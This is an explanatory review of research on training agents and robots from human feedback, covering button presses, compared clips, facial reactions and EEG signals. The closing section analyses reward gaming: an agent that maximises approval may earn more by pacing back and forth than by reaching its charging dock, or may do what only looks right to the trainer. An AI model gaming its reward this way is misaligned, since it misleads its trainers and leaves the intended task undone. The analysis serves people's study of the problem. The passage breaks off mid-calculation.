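Each program did best with the feedback it was designed for, and COACH, once it had a trace, did better than the others with the other kinds. The results for TAMER need some caution, because the simulated version added up all the feedback, whereas Knox and Stone's program moves its prediction part of the way towards each new piece. Suppose an action earns five presses of "good" while the agent is performing badly and one "bad" after it has improved. The sum is still 4, so the simulated agent goes on rating the action highly. With a learning rate of 0.5, Knox and Stone's rule would have brought the prediction below zero. The 29% therefore doesn't show how often TAMER itself would fail.

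### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues had to deal with slow human reactions when training a real robot. They used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It could go forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. People's feedback usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after what prompted it, and by then the robot has chosen another 6 to 24 actions.

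The real-time version of COACH applies feedback to what the robot was doing six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. It also uses eligibility traces, which here record the policy changes that would make recent actions more likely, and multiplies them by the feedback.

The trainer held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4, and several quick presses added up. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace that shrank by 5% per step, so an action's share of the feedback halved in under half a second. The +4 button's trace shrank by only 0.01% per step and took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions at once.

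One of the researchers trained the robot to do five things with a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking it. TAMER learned the first three but failed at the last two, which the trainer built up from simpler behaviours. To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, for example, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it +4 feedback. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER couldn't learn this way because it credits feedback only to actions in the last fraction of a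 second.

On the back-and-forth task, TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this kind of forgetting in a simpler test. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay still by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they pressed "good" once, it drove forward.

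TAMER learns to predict the size of the feedback, so praise that is smaller than predicted lowers the prediction. Suppose it predicts 4 for staying and 3 for driving, and the trainer says "good" once, which counts as 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4), or 2.5, and driving now has the higher prediction. Complete silence would have left the prediction unchanged, since TAMER ignores it. The problem therefore arises when trainers give less praise but don't stop. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

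The study shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but not that it would beat TAMER with ordinary trainers. The only trainer was an inventor of the method, who deliberately gave less praise over time and gave more for larger improvements. TAMER might have done better if the trainer had followed Knox and Stone's instructions. The robot used a variant of the update rule that changed preferences more directly, so the convergence argument for the basic rule doesn't automatically apply.

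Under the basic rule, an agent can come to favor an action so strongly that feedback barely changes its behavior. In the two-move example, one "bad" lowers the preference for an action by 0.5 × α when that action has a probability of 50%, but by only 0.001 × α when the probability is 99.9%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in the video game Minecraft, where a COACH agent sometimes repeated a single action and no amount of feedback could stop it.

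Deep COACH uses a neural network and keeps the action probabilities close together, so that a few feedback presses are enough to change the agent's most likely action. It also stores short stretches of experience that end in feedback and learns from them repeatedly. In 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 presses, it learned to walk to a gold block and, in a separate task, to patrol the edges of a room. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped frequently on patrol. Two of the researchers behind Deep COACH did all the training, and the team left tests with ordinary users for later.

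### Do trainers fall silent because the learner improves?

If feedback tracks the advantage, trainers should praise less as the learner improves. This would explain why they give less feedback over time without assuming that they are bored or tired. But the decline is poor evidence that feedback tracks the advantage, because a trainer with fixed standards who punishes every mistake also gives less feedback as mistakes become rarer.

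Arumugam and colleagues describe the feedback given to Deep COACH as policy-dependent because it gradually decreased as the agent learned to reach the block. But most of it was punishment for early mistakes, which would have decreased anyway as the agent improved. Feedback to Deep TAMER also declined, and the trainers knew the theory that feedback depends on the learner's policy.

A better test measures praise per correct action and punishment per mistake. Tiredness should reduce both. If feedback follows the advantage, praise for a correct action should fall while punishment for a mistake grows, from 0 to −2 for the worst action in the example above. Some of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers shifted this way, beginning to punish mistakes they had earlier ignored, but most kept the same strategy throughout.

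Cobot's two devoted users may have given less feedback because it improved, but this doesn't explain the overall decline in feedback in the chat room, since most users saw no improvement. Progress can also lead people to give more feedback, as Sophie's trainers did once they saw that their feedback was helping.

### What later studies have tested

Researchers have generally accepted the 2017 result and built on it. Bahrpeyma, for instance, cited it in 2026 as having shown that feedback is policy-dependent. But no one seems to have directly tested whether feedback changes in proportion to the advantage. Such a test would vary how often the learner already takes an action and measure how people's feedback on that action changes. The closest later experiments addressed somewhat different questions.

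In Ji and Chen's plots, similar behaviour received very different ratings, though this pattern was less clear in bowling than in the other two games. If feedback followed the advantage, the same behaviour would earn less praise later on. The plots can't show whether this happened, because their colours represent the ratings, not when the trainer gave them.

The best-controlled evidence comes from physical corrections. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would succeed in 75% of the 64 attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it necessary. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed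 a script.

People more often failed to correct the incompetent robot when it needed help, and they were more sensitive to poor behaviour by the competent one, at least when its movements were direct or made its goal obvious. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and let more of its mistakes pass. The result fits the idea that feedback reflects advantage (how much better or worse an action is than the robot's usual behaviour), because a mistake is a bigger departure for a robot that is normally right.

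But people may also have been saving effort with the incompetent robot, which needed 48 corrections while the competent one needed only 16. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot, which the advantage doesn't explain, because a successful movement is never worse than what the robot usually does. Since each robot's competence stayed the same, the study doesn't show how people respond to a robot that improves.

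A designer might also avoid the problem by asking people a different question. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed two groups of 18 people recordings of a robot making tea. One group rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100, and the other estimated how much of the task it had completed. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup on the table instead of setting it down, but still finished the task. The average performance rating at the end was 63, compared with 95 for a flawless recording. The progress estimates for the two recordings were almost the same, at 89 and 92.

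Progress estimates therefore depended less on how the robot had reached its current state, and people also tended to agree more closely on them in the imperfect recordings. However, people rated fixed recordings, so it is unclear whether their estimates would stay as stable while a robot was learning from them.

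## Does the method work on physical robots and from camera images?

In a game, the program has exact information about the state, and its actions take effect at once. A physical robot's sensors can fail and its motors can respond late, and the trainer may not notice either problem. Knox, Stone and Breazeal encountered both problems when they used TAMER to train Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels (*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, 2013).

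### Teaching Nexi five behaviours

Knox, the only trainer, moved an object around the room and taught Nexi how to respond to it. The program received two numbers, the distance to the object and its direction. It chose between turning left, turning right, driving forward and staying still. Knox held a presentation remote with buttons for +1 and −1. Other buttons switched learning on and off and stopped the robot if it was about to hit something.

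The two numbers came from a motion-capture system, which located the robot and the object using infrared cameras in the room rather than Nexi's own cameras. The TurtleBot trained with COACH learned from its own camera, but in tasks with only two brightly coloured objects.

To predict the feedback for an action, Nexi's program looked up how Knox had judged that action in similar situations. It used roughly the square root of the number of judgements it had for that action, so with nine judgements of driving forward it used the three from the most similar situations. Judgements from less similar situations counted for less, so one early "bad" wouldn't make Nexi avoid an action everywhere. If the three judgements were −1, +1 and +1 and counted for 90%, 80% and 70%, the prediction would be (−0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.2.

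| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Minutes with learning on | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up to it and stop just short of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Drive towards the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still while the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
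| Magnetic control | Move away from an object held behind its back, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

These times are for the successful sessions. Several others failed, nearly always because Knox and the program had different information. Most often, the object had left the range of the infrared cameras. The program then kept using the object's last known position, while Knox, who could still see the object, judged Nexi by the object's actual position. If the object was now on Nexi's left but the program still had it on the right, a "bad" for turning right taught Nexi the opposite of what Knox meant. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the object.

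Nexi also took a moment to start moving after each change of action, so a press could be credited to the wrong action. The researchers therefore made every action last longer, 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for anything else. This made the robot slow, and at its intended speed it covered about 11 centimetres in one forward action.

Once the alarm was in place, Knox taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions, all much faster than the first. The speedup can't be attributed to the alarm alone, because by then Knox also had another half day of practice and a better training strategy.

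Knox and colleagues mention a related experiment by Crick and colleagues, in which people steered a robot by remote control. Some saw a video of the robot's surroundings, and others saw only what the robot could sense. The second group steered worse, but the robot learned more from their demonstrations. For trainers who give feedback, too, seeing what the robot senses may matter more than having a good view of the room.

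### Steering an arm while judging it

A powered artificial arm turns electrical signals from its wearer's muscles into movement. Adjusting it usually takes a specialist. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) wanted wearers to be able to adjust the arm themselves by approving or disapproving of what it does.

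This earlier program had its own critic, which learned to predict future reward from the trainer's key presses, whereas COACH puts a person in the critic's place. For the elbow and the wrist, the actor drew a speed from a bell curve. When the reward was better than the critic had predicted, the program moved the curve towards the speed it had just tried. As the predictions improved, the curve narrowed and the arm moved more steadily. The researchers warn that inconsistent feedback could widen the curve again and spoil a good policy.

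The trainer watched a picture of the arm with the desired position drawn over it and pressed a key to give +0.5 or −0.5. After less than ten minutes of training, the arm was in the right position most of the time, even with muscle signals from a different day. Some positions were consistently a little off, which Pilarski and colleagues attributed to what the trainer had accepted as good enough.

The program chose new speeds every five milliseconds, far faster than anyone can press a key. To compensate, it carried part of each reward over to the following steps. But the published formula carries over only 1% per step, so almost nothing is left after ten milliseconds. It also applies the reward to actions after the key press, whereas TAMER applies it to actions before the press. The method probably worked because the arm had to hold each position for ten seconds, so it was usually still doing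 much the same thing when the trainer pressed the key.

The trainer also had an easier job than a real wearer would. The arm was simulated and the muscle signals were recordings from one able-bodied person, so the trainer didn't have to operate the arm while judging it.

Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, had one person give control signals and feedback to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, at the same time. The robot's right arm bent and straightened in a fixed rhythm, and the program had to learn to make the left elbow copy it. The participant, a 28-year-old man, wore an armband that measured the activity of his forearm muscles. He flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with the robot's right arm, which gave the program a signal it could use to control the left arm, and pressed keys to reward or punish the program for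 how the left arm moved.

Human feedback alone led to the largest errors of the four kinds of reward the researchers tried. Adding human feedback to a simple coded reward seemed to help, but the evidence is weak because the study had one participant and used a mixture of physical and simulated robots. The researchers describe the double task as mentally demanding and warn that lapses of attention make feedback noisy.

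A year later, Mathewson and Pilarski tested 13 people on a simulated Nao robot (*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, 2017). Each person did three runs of about five minutes in random order. In one they only steered, in another they only gave feedback, and in the third they did both. A coded reward was active throughout.

| | Effect of doing both at once |
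|---|---|
| Number of key presses | No significant difference, though individuals tended to press less |
| Timing of key presses | Fewer presses just after the target arm began to move |
| Muscle signal | No significant difference in error, though it seemed more variable |
| The robot's final accuracy | No significant difference, though it was worse for some individuals |

The abstract says that people gave less feedback when they also had to steer, but the counts show only a tendency in that direction. The timing of the feedback is more informative. When the target arm moved, people concentrated on their own wrist, and they went back to pressing keys once the robot had settled. The program therefore got the least feedback while the elbow had to change position, the part of the task where it could go most wrong.

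The researchers counted and timed the presses but didn't report how many were correct, so we don't know whether the feedback also became less accurate. We can't tell from the robot's final accuracy either, because it was about as good in the runs without human feedback. The coded reward was evidently enough for this task. Differences between people may matter more than the double load. Some participants pressed more than 400 times and others far less, and the robots of those who pressed most tended to do better.

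### Learning from a screen in fifteen minutes

The programs for Nexi and Nao each took only two numbers as input, whereas a camera image contains tens of thousands. Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues presented in 2017, was designed to learn from that much input without more work from the trainer. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the input was the two latest images of the screen, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total.

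Learning what these pictures contain from key presses alone would take far more presses than a person can give. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the system beforehand, without a human trainer. One network, the encoder, compressed each input into a much shorter list of numbers, and a second network rebuilt the pictures from that list. The researchers trained both on screens from random play until the rebuilt pictures were close to the originals, then kept the encoder fixed. During training with a person, the program only had to adjust a small network, with two layers of 16 units, that used the compressed list to predict the trainer's feedback on each of the game's four actions.

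The program also used every press many times, storing each one with the screens and actions it might refer to. It learned from a new press immediately, and every ten steps it also learned from a random selection of stored presses. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the program made about four updates from new feedback and ten from old. The drawback is that it never deletes a stored press, so praise for a clumsy early throw stays in the training data even after the trainer expects better.

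Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for fifteen. Each person pressed the feedback buttons roughly 1,000 times. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' own, and after fifteen it was higher than that of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents beat their trainers, and the other three did about as well as theirs.

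The original TAMER, with five trainers, learned nothing useful from the same pictures. Double DQN and A3C, two programs that learn only from the game's points, also made no progress in fifteen minutes. In earlier published results, they still hadn't learned to bowl well after 50 to 100 million steps.

The result is good evidence that people can judge a throw better than they can make one, but two games give only a rough measure of how well the trainers could play. Bowling also suits this kind of training because the player makes only a few decisions per throw and the trainer soon sees how each one turned out. The self-taught programs also failed partly because of how the game was set up. When Zhang and colleagues later used a version in which the agent chooses just three numbers per throw (where to start, when to steer and in which direction), a self-taught program did nearly as well as those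 with a human trainer.

A game screen is also much easier to interpret than the view from a moving robot. The bowling game always shows the whole lane from the same angle, with nothing hidden or out of range.

### Why did researchers turn to recorded clips?

A trainer can easily spend fifteen minutes teaching an agent, but many agents need far more experience than that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considered systems that practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. One trainer would need 25 working weeks to watch 1,000 hours of practice. The paper concluded that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

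In their method, a person watches two recorded clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or skips the pair. A reward model scores each moment of behaviour and adds up the scores in each clip. It learns from the person's answers to give preferred clips higher totals. If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning program trains the agent to maximise these scores. The researchers asked for 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks. Each answer took three to five seconds, so 700 took between 35 minutes and an hour. Across all the experiments, including Atari games, each task took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

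Researchers switched to clips mainly to save trainers' time, but clips also avoid two difficulties with live buttons. Reaction time no longer matters, because each answer applies to a particular pair of clips, though the program still has to work out which moment in a clip made the difference. Trainers also don't need to keep to a consistent scoring scale, so someone whose standards have risen can still say which of two movements is better. But if the trainer's idea of good behaviour changes, early and late answers may contradict each other. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some tasks, and about as useful for learning.

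For some robots, a single action is also hard to judge. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the example of simulated bodies that have many joints and don't resemble a human's. People can see which of two clips shows better walking, but few could say whether one small joint movement was good. In a study with human raters, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found clips of 50 steps too short to judge and settled on a limit of 200, since much longer clips are harder for the program to learn from.

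The method takes less human time but requires more practice by the robot. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 comparisons over 200,000 steps while a simulated robot arm learned to open a window. That was one comparison for every 500 steps, compared with one key press for every 25 in Deep TAMER. PEBBLE, an established program of this kind, struggled with so few answers, while one that began with a rough coded reward learned faster. A simulator can run 200,000 steps quickly, but at Nexi's pace of 1.5 seconds per step, they would take more than 80 hours.

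Human feedback is easier to justify for a physical robot than for a software agent, because practice is slow and expensive and someone often has to stand by in case the robot breaks something. That person can also give feedback.

### Live feedback since 2024

Zhang and colleagues complain that most studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often the designers themselves. This is true of Nexi, the TurtleBot and Deep COACH. They tested their system, GUIDE, with 50 trainers, and its agents learned from images. Because the ratings were continuous, the program could shift them all back by a fixed delay. They set the delay at two seconds in bowling and one second in the two maze games, based on trials with themselves.

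GUIDE's gain of up to 30% in success rate came from the maze games, and in bowling it had only a slight advantage. In the maze games it also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, averaged over all 50 trainers. Unlike Deep TAMER, GUIDE also learned from the environment reward, so this gap doesn't show that continuous ratings are that much better than key presses.

Even with ten minutes of continuous feedback, how well the agents performed depended heavily on the trainer. Before the training, participants took six short tests of skills such as reacting quickly and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 people who scored best trained better agents than the full group of 50. With Ji and Chen's voting method, this difference largely disappeared. Pooling everyone's feedback to train one model worked less well in the maze games, probably because people had given conflicting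 ratings to similar behaviour.

People who train physical robot arms now often give much less feedback than Knox gave Nexi. In *USER* (2026), a system for training robots in the real world, operators give 1 for success and 0 otherwise. When the task was to insert a peg into a hole, a trained reward model gave this feedback about as well as the operators did, so even this much may not always need to come from a human.

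While the robot is moving, the person is more likely to take over the controls than to criticise. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, reports promising results from combining corrections with judgements, since the judgements let an expert discard bad examples before the robot learns from them. An operator who does both has two tasks to manage, like the people who steered and judged the Nao. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) covers eight tasks on a real robot. The operator steers with a device that moves in step with the robot's arm, and uses a foot pedal to signal interventions and correct the reward, which leaves the hands free for steering.

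In *Training in Deployment* (2026), the robot learns while it is at work. The operator can take over with a virtual-reality controller, give control back without restarting the task, and confirm at the end that the robot has completed it. The program plans several actions ahead. At each handover it deletes the remaining ones so that the robot doesn't carry out a movement planned before the operator stepped in.

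People still give feedback on every action where judging is part of the purpose. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), a child teaches a robot that runs TAMER by marking each of its answers right (+1) or wrong (−1). Judging the answers makes the child think about the material, so a robot that could learn without the child would be of no use here.

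## Can reactions that nobody meant as feedback train an agent?

People who watch a robot often frown, nod or raise an eyebrow without meaning to tell it anything. Many researchers call these involuntary reactions "implicit feedback", a term they also use for a trainer's silence. But silence is informative only because the trainer could have pressed a button and has habits about when to do so, while someone who frowns may not even know that a machine is learning from the frown.

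Involuntary reactions appeal to researchers because people have them anyway, so nobody has to press buttons or think about teaching. Brain signals could also let people who have difficulty moving or speaking train a robot. But a reaction usually carries less information than deliberate feedback and is harder to interpret.

### Watching a taxi lose money

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, divide the problem into two stages. In the first, people watch an agent perform a task whose rewards the researchers already know, and a model learns to predict those rewards from the viewers' faces. In the second, the researchers use the model to evaluate behaviour from faces alone. Because the model never receives information about the task, they can also apply it to a different one.

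Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three episodes of a taxi driving around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. It kept switching at random between chasing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so it often did badly. To make the viewers care, the researchers tied each viewer's pay to the taxi's earnings and handed out the money in poker chips. Viewers also chose their taxi, though the choice affected only its appearance.

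Six of the researchers first tried to read the viewers' faces. They watched each viewer alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three objects by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance.

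The model used software to measure the viewer's facial movements and head position in each video frame. A neural network estimated how likely each of the three rewards was from a short stretch of these measurements. The program then used these estimates to work out what each object was worth. Three objects and three rewards can be matched in six ways, which all start out equally likely. If the taxi picks up a passenger and the network gives a 50% probability to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5, the two matchings in which passengers are worth +6 rise from 17% to 25% each. Further reactions raise or lower these probabilities again.

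The model ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024) on episodes held out of training, but it had already learned from other recordings of the same people. To test it with new people during the pandemic, the researchers had to recruit ten friends, who watched at home without pay while the taxi learned from their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by random driving. In seven, the program ended up favouring a matching that leads to the best driving, but it had become confident in only three.

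Fourteen of the original viewers had also watched a real robot arm sort drink cans into a recycling bin, sometimes picking up the wrong object. The researchers used the taxi model to score how positive each face looked and averaged the scores over each movement and over all viewers. The resulting ranking of eight arm movements had a tau of 0.70 (p = 0.034), which is good evidence that facial reactions have something in common across tasks. However, the model had already learned from these viewers, and averaging over them removes much of the noise, whereas a household robot would often see only one person's face.

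The recordings also showed that people tended to frown after bad events and nod after good ones, typically about a second and a half later. Smiles were common but had no strong link to either kind of event, which makes them a poor sign of approval, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. People's reactions to losing 1 point and losing 5 looked much alike.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other things from faces, including whether an action was the best available and how much better or worse it was than the taxi's usual behaviour. These models did no better than guessing the average. The researchers suspect a technical cause, since two neighbouring moments can look almost identical yet have different labels. In this experiment, though, faces revealed good and bad events but not the far-sighted judgement that TAMER expects from a key press. On the nine-square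 floor, a viewer's face might show that the robot has reached the dock without showing which first move was right. The taxi avoided this problem because its program used the inferred rewards to plan ahead.

### Reading a mistake from brain activity

An error-related potential is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. Researchers record it by electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. When a device misreads a user's command, the voltage typically peaks after about 0.2 seconds, dips at 0.25 and peaks again at 0.32, according to *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014). But *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reports that the peaks and their timings differ between studies, even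 for similar tasks.

A program therefore has to learn the pattern from examples. Someone watches a machine that is programmed to make some mistakes, and the program stores a short piece of the person's EEG after each movement, labelled "correct" or "error". A decoder learns from these examples to estimate the probability that a new piece of EEG followed an error. The learning program can turn this probability into a reward, for example −1 when an error seems more likely than not and +1 otherwise.

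In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), twelve people taught three devices this way: a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Each device had to find a target that only the person knew. To train the decoder, each person first watched about 350 movements, with a fifth of them wrong at first. The device then used Q-learning to learn from the decoded signals. In 100 movements it reached the target 12 to 13 times on average, compared with about twice for a device moving at random. Both arms also learned to reach targets not used to train the decoder.

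The decoder was right only 73% to 74% of the time. That accuracy would be poor for an emergency stop, but the device can still learn from the decoder's output if the mistakes are random. It needs more repetitions, as it would with a trainer who sometimes hits the wrong key.

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), people steered a real robot arm with hand gestures of their own choosing. The robot had to learn which gesture meant left, right or forward. Its only reward during the session came from a decoder that used the person's EEG to judge whether each movement was correct. Averaged over seven people, the decoder was 90% accurate, with errors and correct movements weighted equally, and the robot chose the right action 92% of the time. The robot learned less from brain signals than the 92% suggests, because the researchers had first trained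 it on another person's gestures with perfect feedback. They skipped this pretraining for one person, and learning was still stable.

### Twelve people who never saw the robot

More recent work has tried harder tasks. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), Kim, Shin and Lee trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and set it down at a marked place without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The EEG reward was 1 minus the probability of an error, so a movement that seemed 30% likely to be a mistake earned 0.7. The program multiplied this reward by a weight and added the result to the environment reward.

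The researchers compared this with a sparse reward, based only on success and collisions, and with a hand-designed reward that also measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The table shows how often the arm completed the task.

| Reward | First third of training | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse plus decoded EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Hand-designed | 6% | 25% | 54% |

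Kim and colleagues call the last two results comparable, although 39% is well below 54%. The gain over the sparse reward is still large. The decoders were mostly 70% to 90% accurate, and the arm also improved with some of the weaker ones.

The main doubt concerns where the signals came from. The EEG recordings came from twelve people in an older data set, none of whom had watched this arm. Judging by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues' description of what is apparently the same data set, the participants had pressed a key to indicate a direction and then seen a robot turn its head that way or the wrong way. Kim and colleagues don't explain how their program chose a recording for each arm movement. If it played the recordings in order, the reward would have been unrelated to what the arm did. If it played an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong, the feedback came from a coded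 rule and the EEG only added realistic noise.

The experiment therefore tests whether an arm can learn from a signal as unreliable as decoded EEG, but it doesn't show that people's brain signals can teach this task. It also can't support the suggestion that the arm took less direct routes because people like it to keep its distance from obstacles, since nobody in the data set had seen the arm near an obstacle.

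*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the same experiment and results, so it adds no further evidence. A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), reports a new experiment but uses the same twelve people's EEG. With a weight of 0.3 on the EEG reward, the arm succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 22% for the sparse reward alone. With a weight of 0.5, it succeeded only 14% of the time. In the first experiment, the highest weight tried, 0.7, had worked best. The task and the reward formula changed between experiments, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a designer evidently can't carry a good weight over from one task to the next.

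Adding the signal to the reward may also be the wrong way to use it. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used a headband that recorded blood flow in the front of the brain with near-infrared light. The recordings came from 21 people who had watched or steered the same kind of simulated arm that the program was training. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made almost no difference, but using it to adjust the Q-values clearly helped. Knox and Stone had also found reward shaping, which adds human feedback to the reward, the weakest of their four successful techniques.

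Even here, the decoder's training labels recorded how far each action departed from a near-optimal policy, not what the viewers thought of the arm. The researchers assumed that the viewers would agree with the labels. A designer who already has such a policy has little need for a person's brain signals, so the method is useful only if the decoder also works on tasks without a known near-optimal policy. Iturrate and colleagues' decoder did this in a small way with new targets.

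### What was the person reacting to?

A trainer who presses a button means to judge the agent, but a frown may be a reaction to something else, such as a text message. Cui and colleagues recorded their viewers in an isolated room with nothing else to watch, and they warn that a distracted user would affect the agent's learning in unexpected ways.

Timing is a problem too, because people also react to what they expect to happen. In the taxi study, facial reactions began anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Brain responses are faster, but a robot's movement lasts a second or two, and nobody knows when the viewer recognises it as wrong. In the gesture experiment, the program therefore examined two overlapping stretches of EEG after each movement began, and counted the movement as correct only if neither seemed to contain a response to an error.

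A program may also mistake surprise for disapproval. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite evidence that error-related potentials arise when an outcome differs from what the person expected. These signals are smaller when errors are common, but they were still present in experiments where 40% or 50% of the movements were wrong, so rarity alone can't explain them.

This could cause trouble in training, because a beginner makes so many mistakes that they stop being surprising. But in Iturrate and colleagues' experiments, the decoder's accuracy changed little while the devices went from moving randomly to taking nearly the best routes. It is less clear what happens when a poor learner suddenly does something clever, since the program would punish the improvement if the viewer's surprise resembled the response to an error.

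### Fitting the decoder to the person

Brain signals differ a great deal from one person to the next. In the gesture experiment with the real arm, accuracy ranged from 73% to 98%. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, found larger differences in blood-flow recordings from 25 people. Their decoders scored 0.61 to 0.72 at telling good behaviour from bad when tested on the same people they were trained on, where chance was 0.50. On new people, they scored 0.44 to 0.54. Training them further on a fifth of the new person's data raised this to between 0.52 and 0.57, still not much better than chance.

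Most systems therefore need a calibration session, which took 25 minutes on average in Iturrate and colleagues' experiments and up to 45. A trainer with a button could have taught a simple task in that time. But the session may not need repeating often. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that EEG decoders have worked just as well several months later. Calibration may even be avoidable. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015), eight people controlled a device on a grid without prior calibration. The program used the constraints of the task to work out both the target and the meaning of the brain signals, much as I-SABL works out both the right actions and the trainer's strategy.

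Giving this feedback also takes some effort. Iturrate and colleagues asked people to save blinks and eye movements for rest periods, because both disturb the EEG. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (2026), Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy review 13 laboratory studies with average detection accuracies between 54% and 87%. In one of these studies, error signals were weaker when people also had to do demanding mental arithmetic, and in another they were weaker when people became bored. Mental demands and boredom are both likely when people work alongside a robot for hours, which is when effortless feedback would be most useful.

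### Consent to being read

Trainers can't withhold an error-related potential the way they can withhold a button press, so consent has to cover reactions that they may be unaware of or would rather keep private. Santaniello and colleagues excluded two of their 25 participants from the analysis because of technical problems or because the participants had not agreed to the release of their brain data.

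Telling people more may also change their reactions. Cui and colleagues told viewers only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes", because viewers who knew the real purpose might have made faces at the taxi deliberately. The viewers had agreed to the recording, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards, which works for a single laboratory session. But the owner of a household robot would have to know from the start that it learns from their face. They might then smile to encourage it or hide their annoyance, and their reactions would no longer be involuntary.

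## What goes wrong when an agent maximises human approval?

An agent that maximises approval learns whatever behaviour earns the most approval, which may not be what the trainer wants. The program may process feedback in a way the trainer didn't intend, so that sensible "goods" and "bads" add up to the wrong incentive. The trainer may reward something that only looks right. Or the trainer may see clearly what the agent is doing and still approve of something other than what the task requires. Experiments with buttons and sliders have mostly involved the first problem, and the positive reward cycle is the clearest example.

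### Why pacing can pay better than arriving

Suppose a robot stands at the end of a corridor, three steps from its charging dock. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the dock and −0.5 for every step back, and the run ends when the robot docks. A person would have no trouble understanding what this trainer wants. But suppose the program treats the feedback as reward to collect, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. The robot can walk to the dock, or it can step forward and back forever:

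finish: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97

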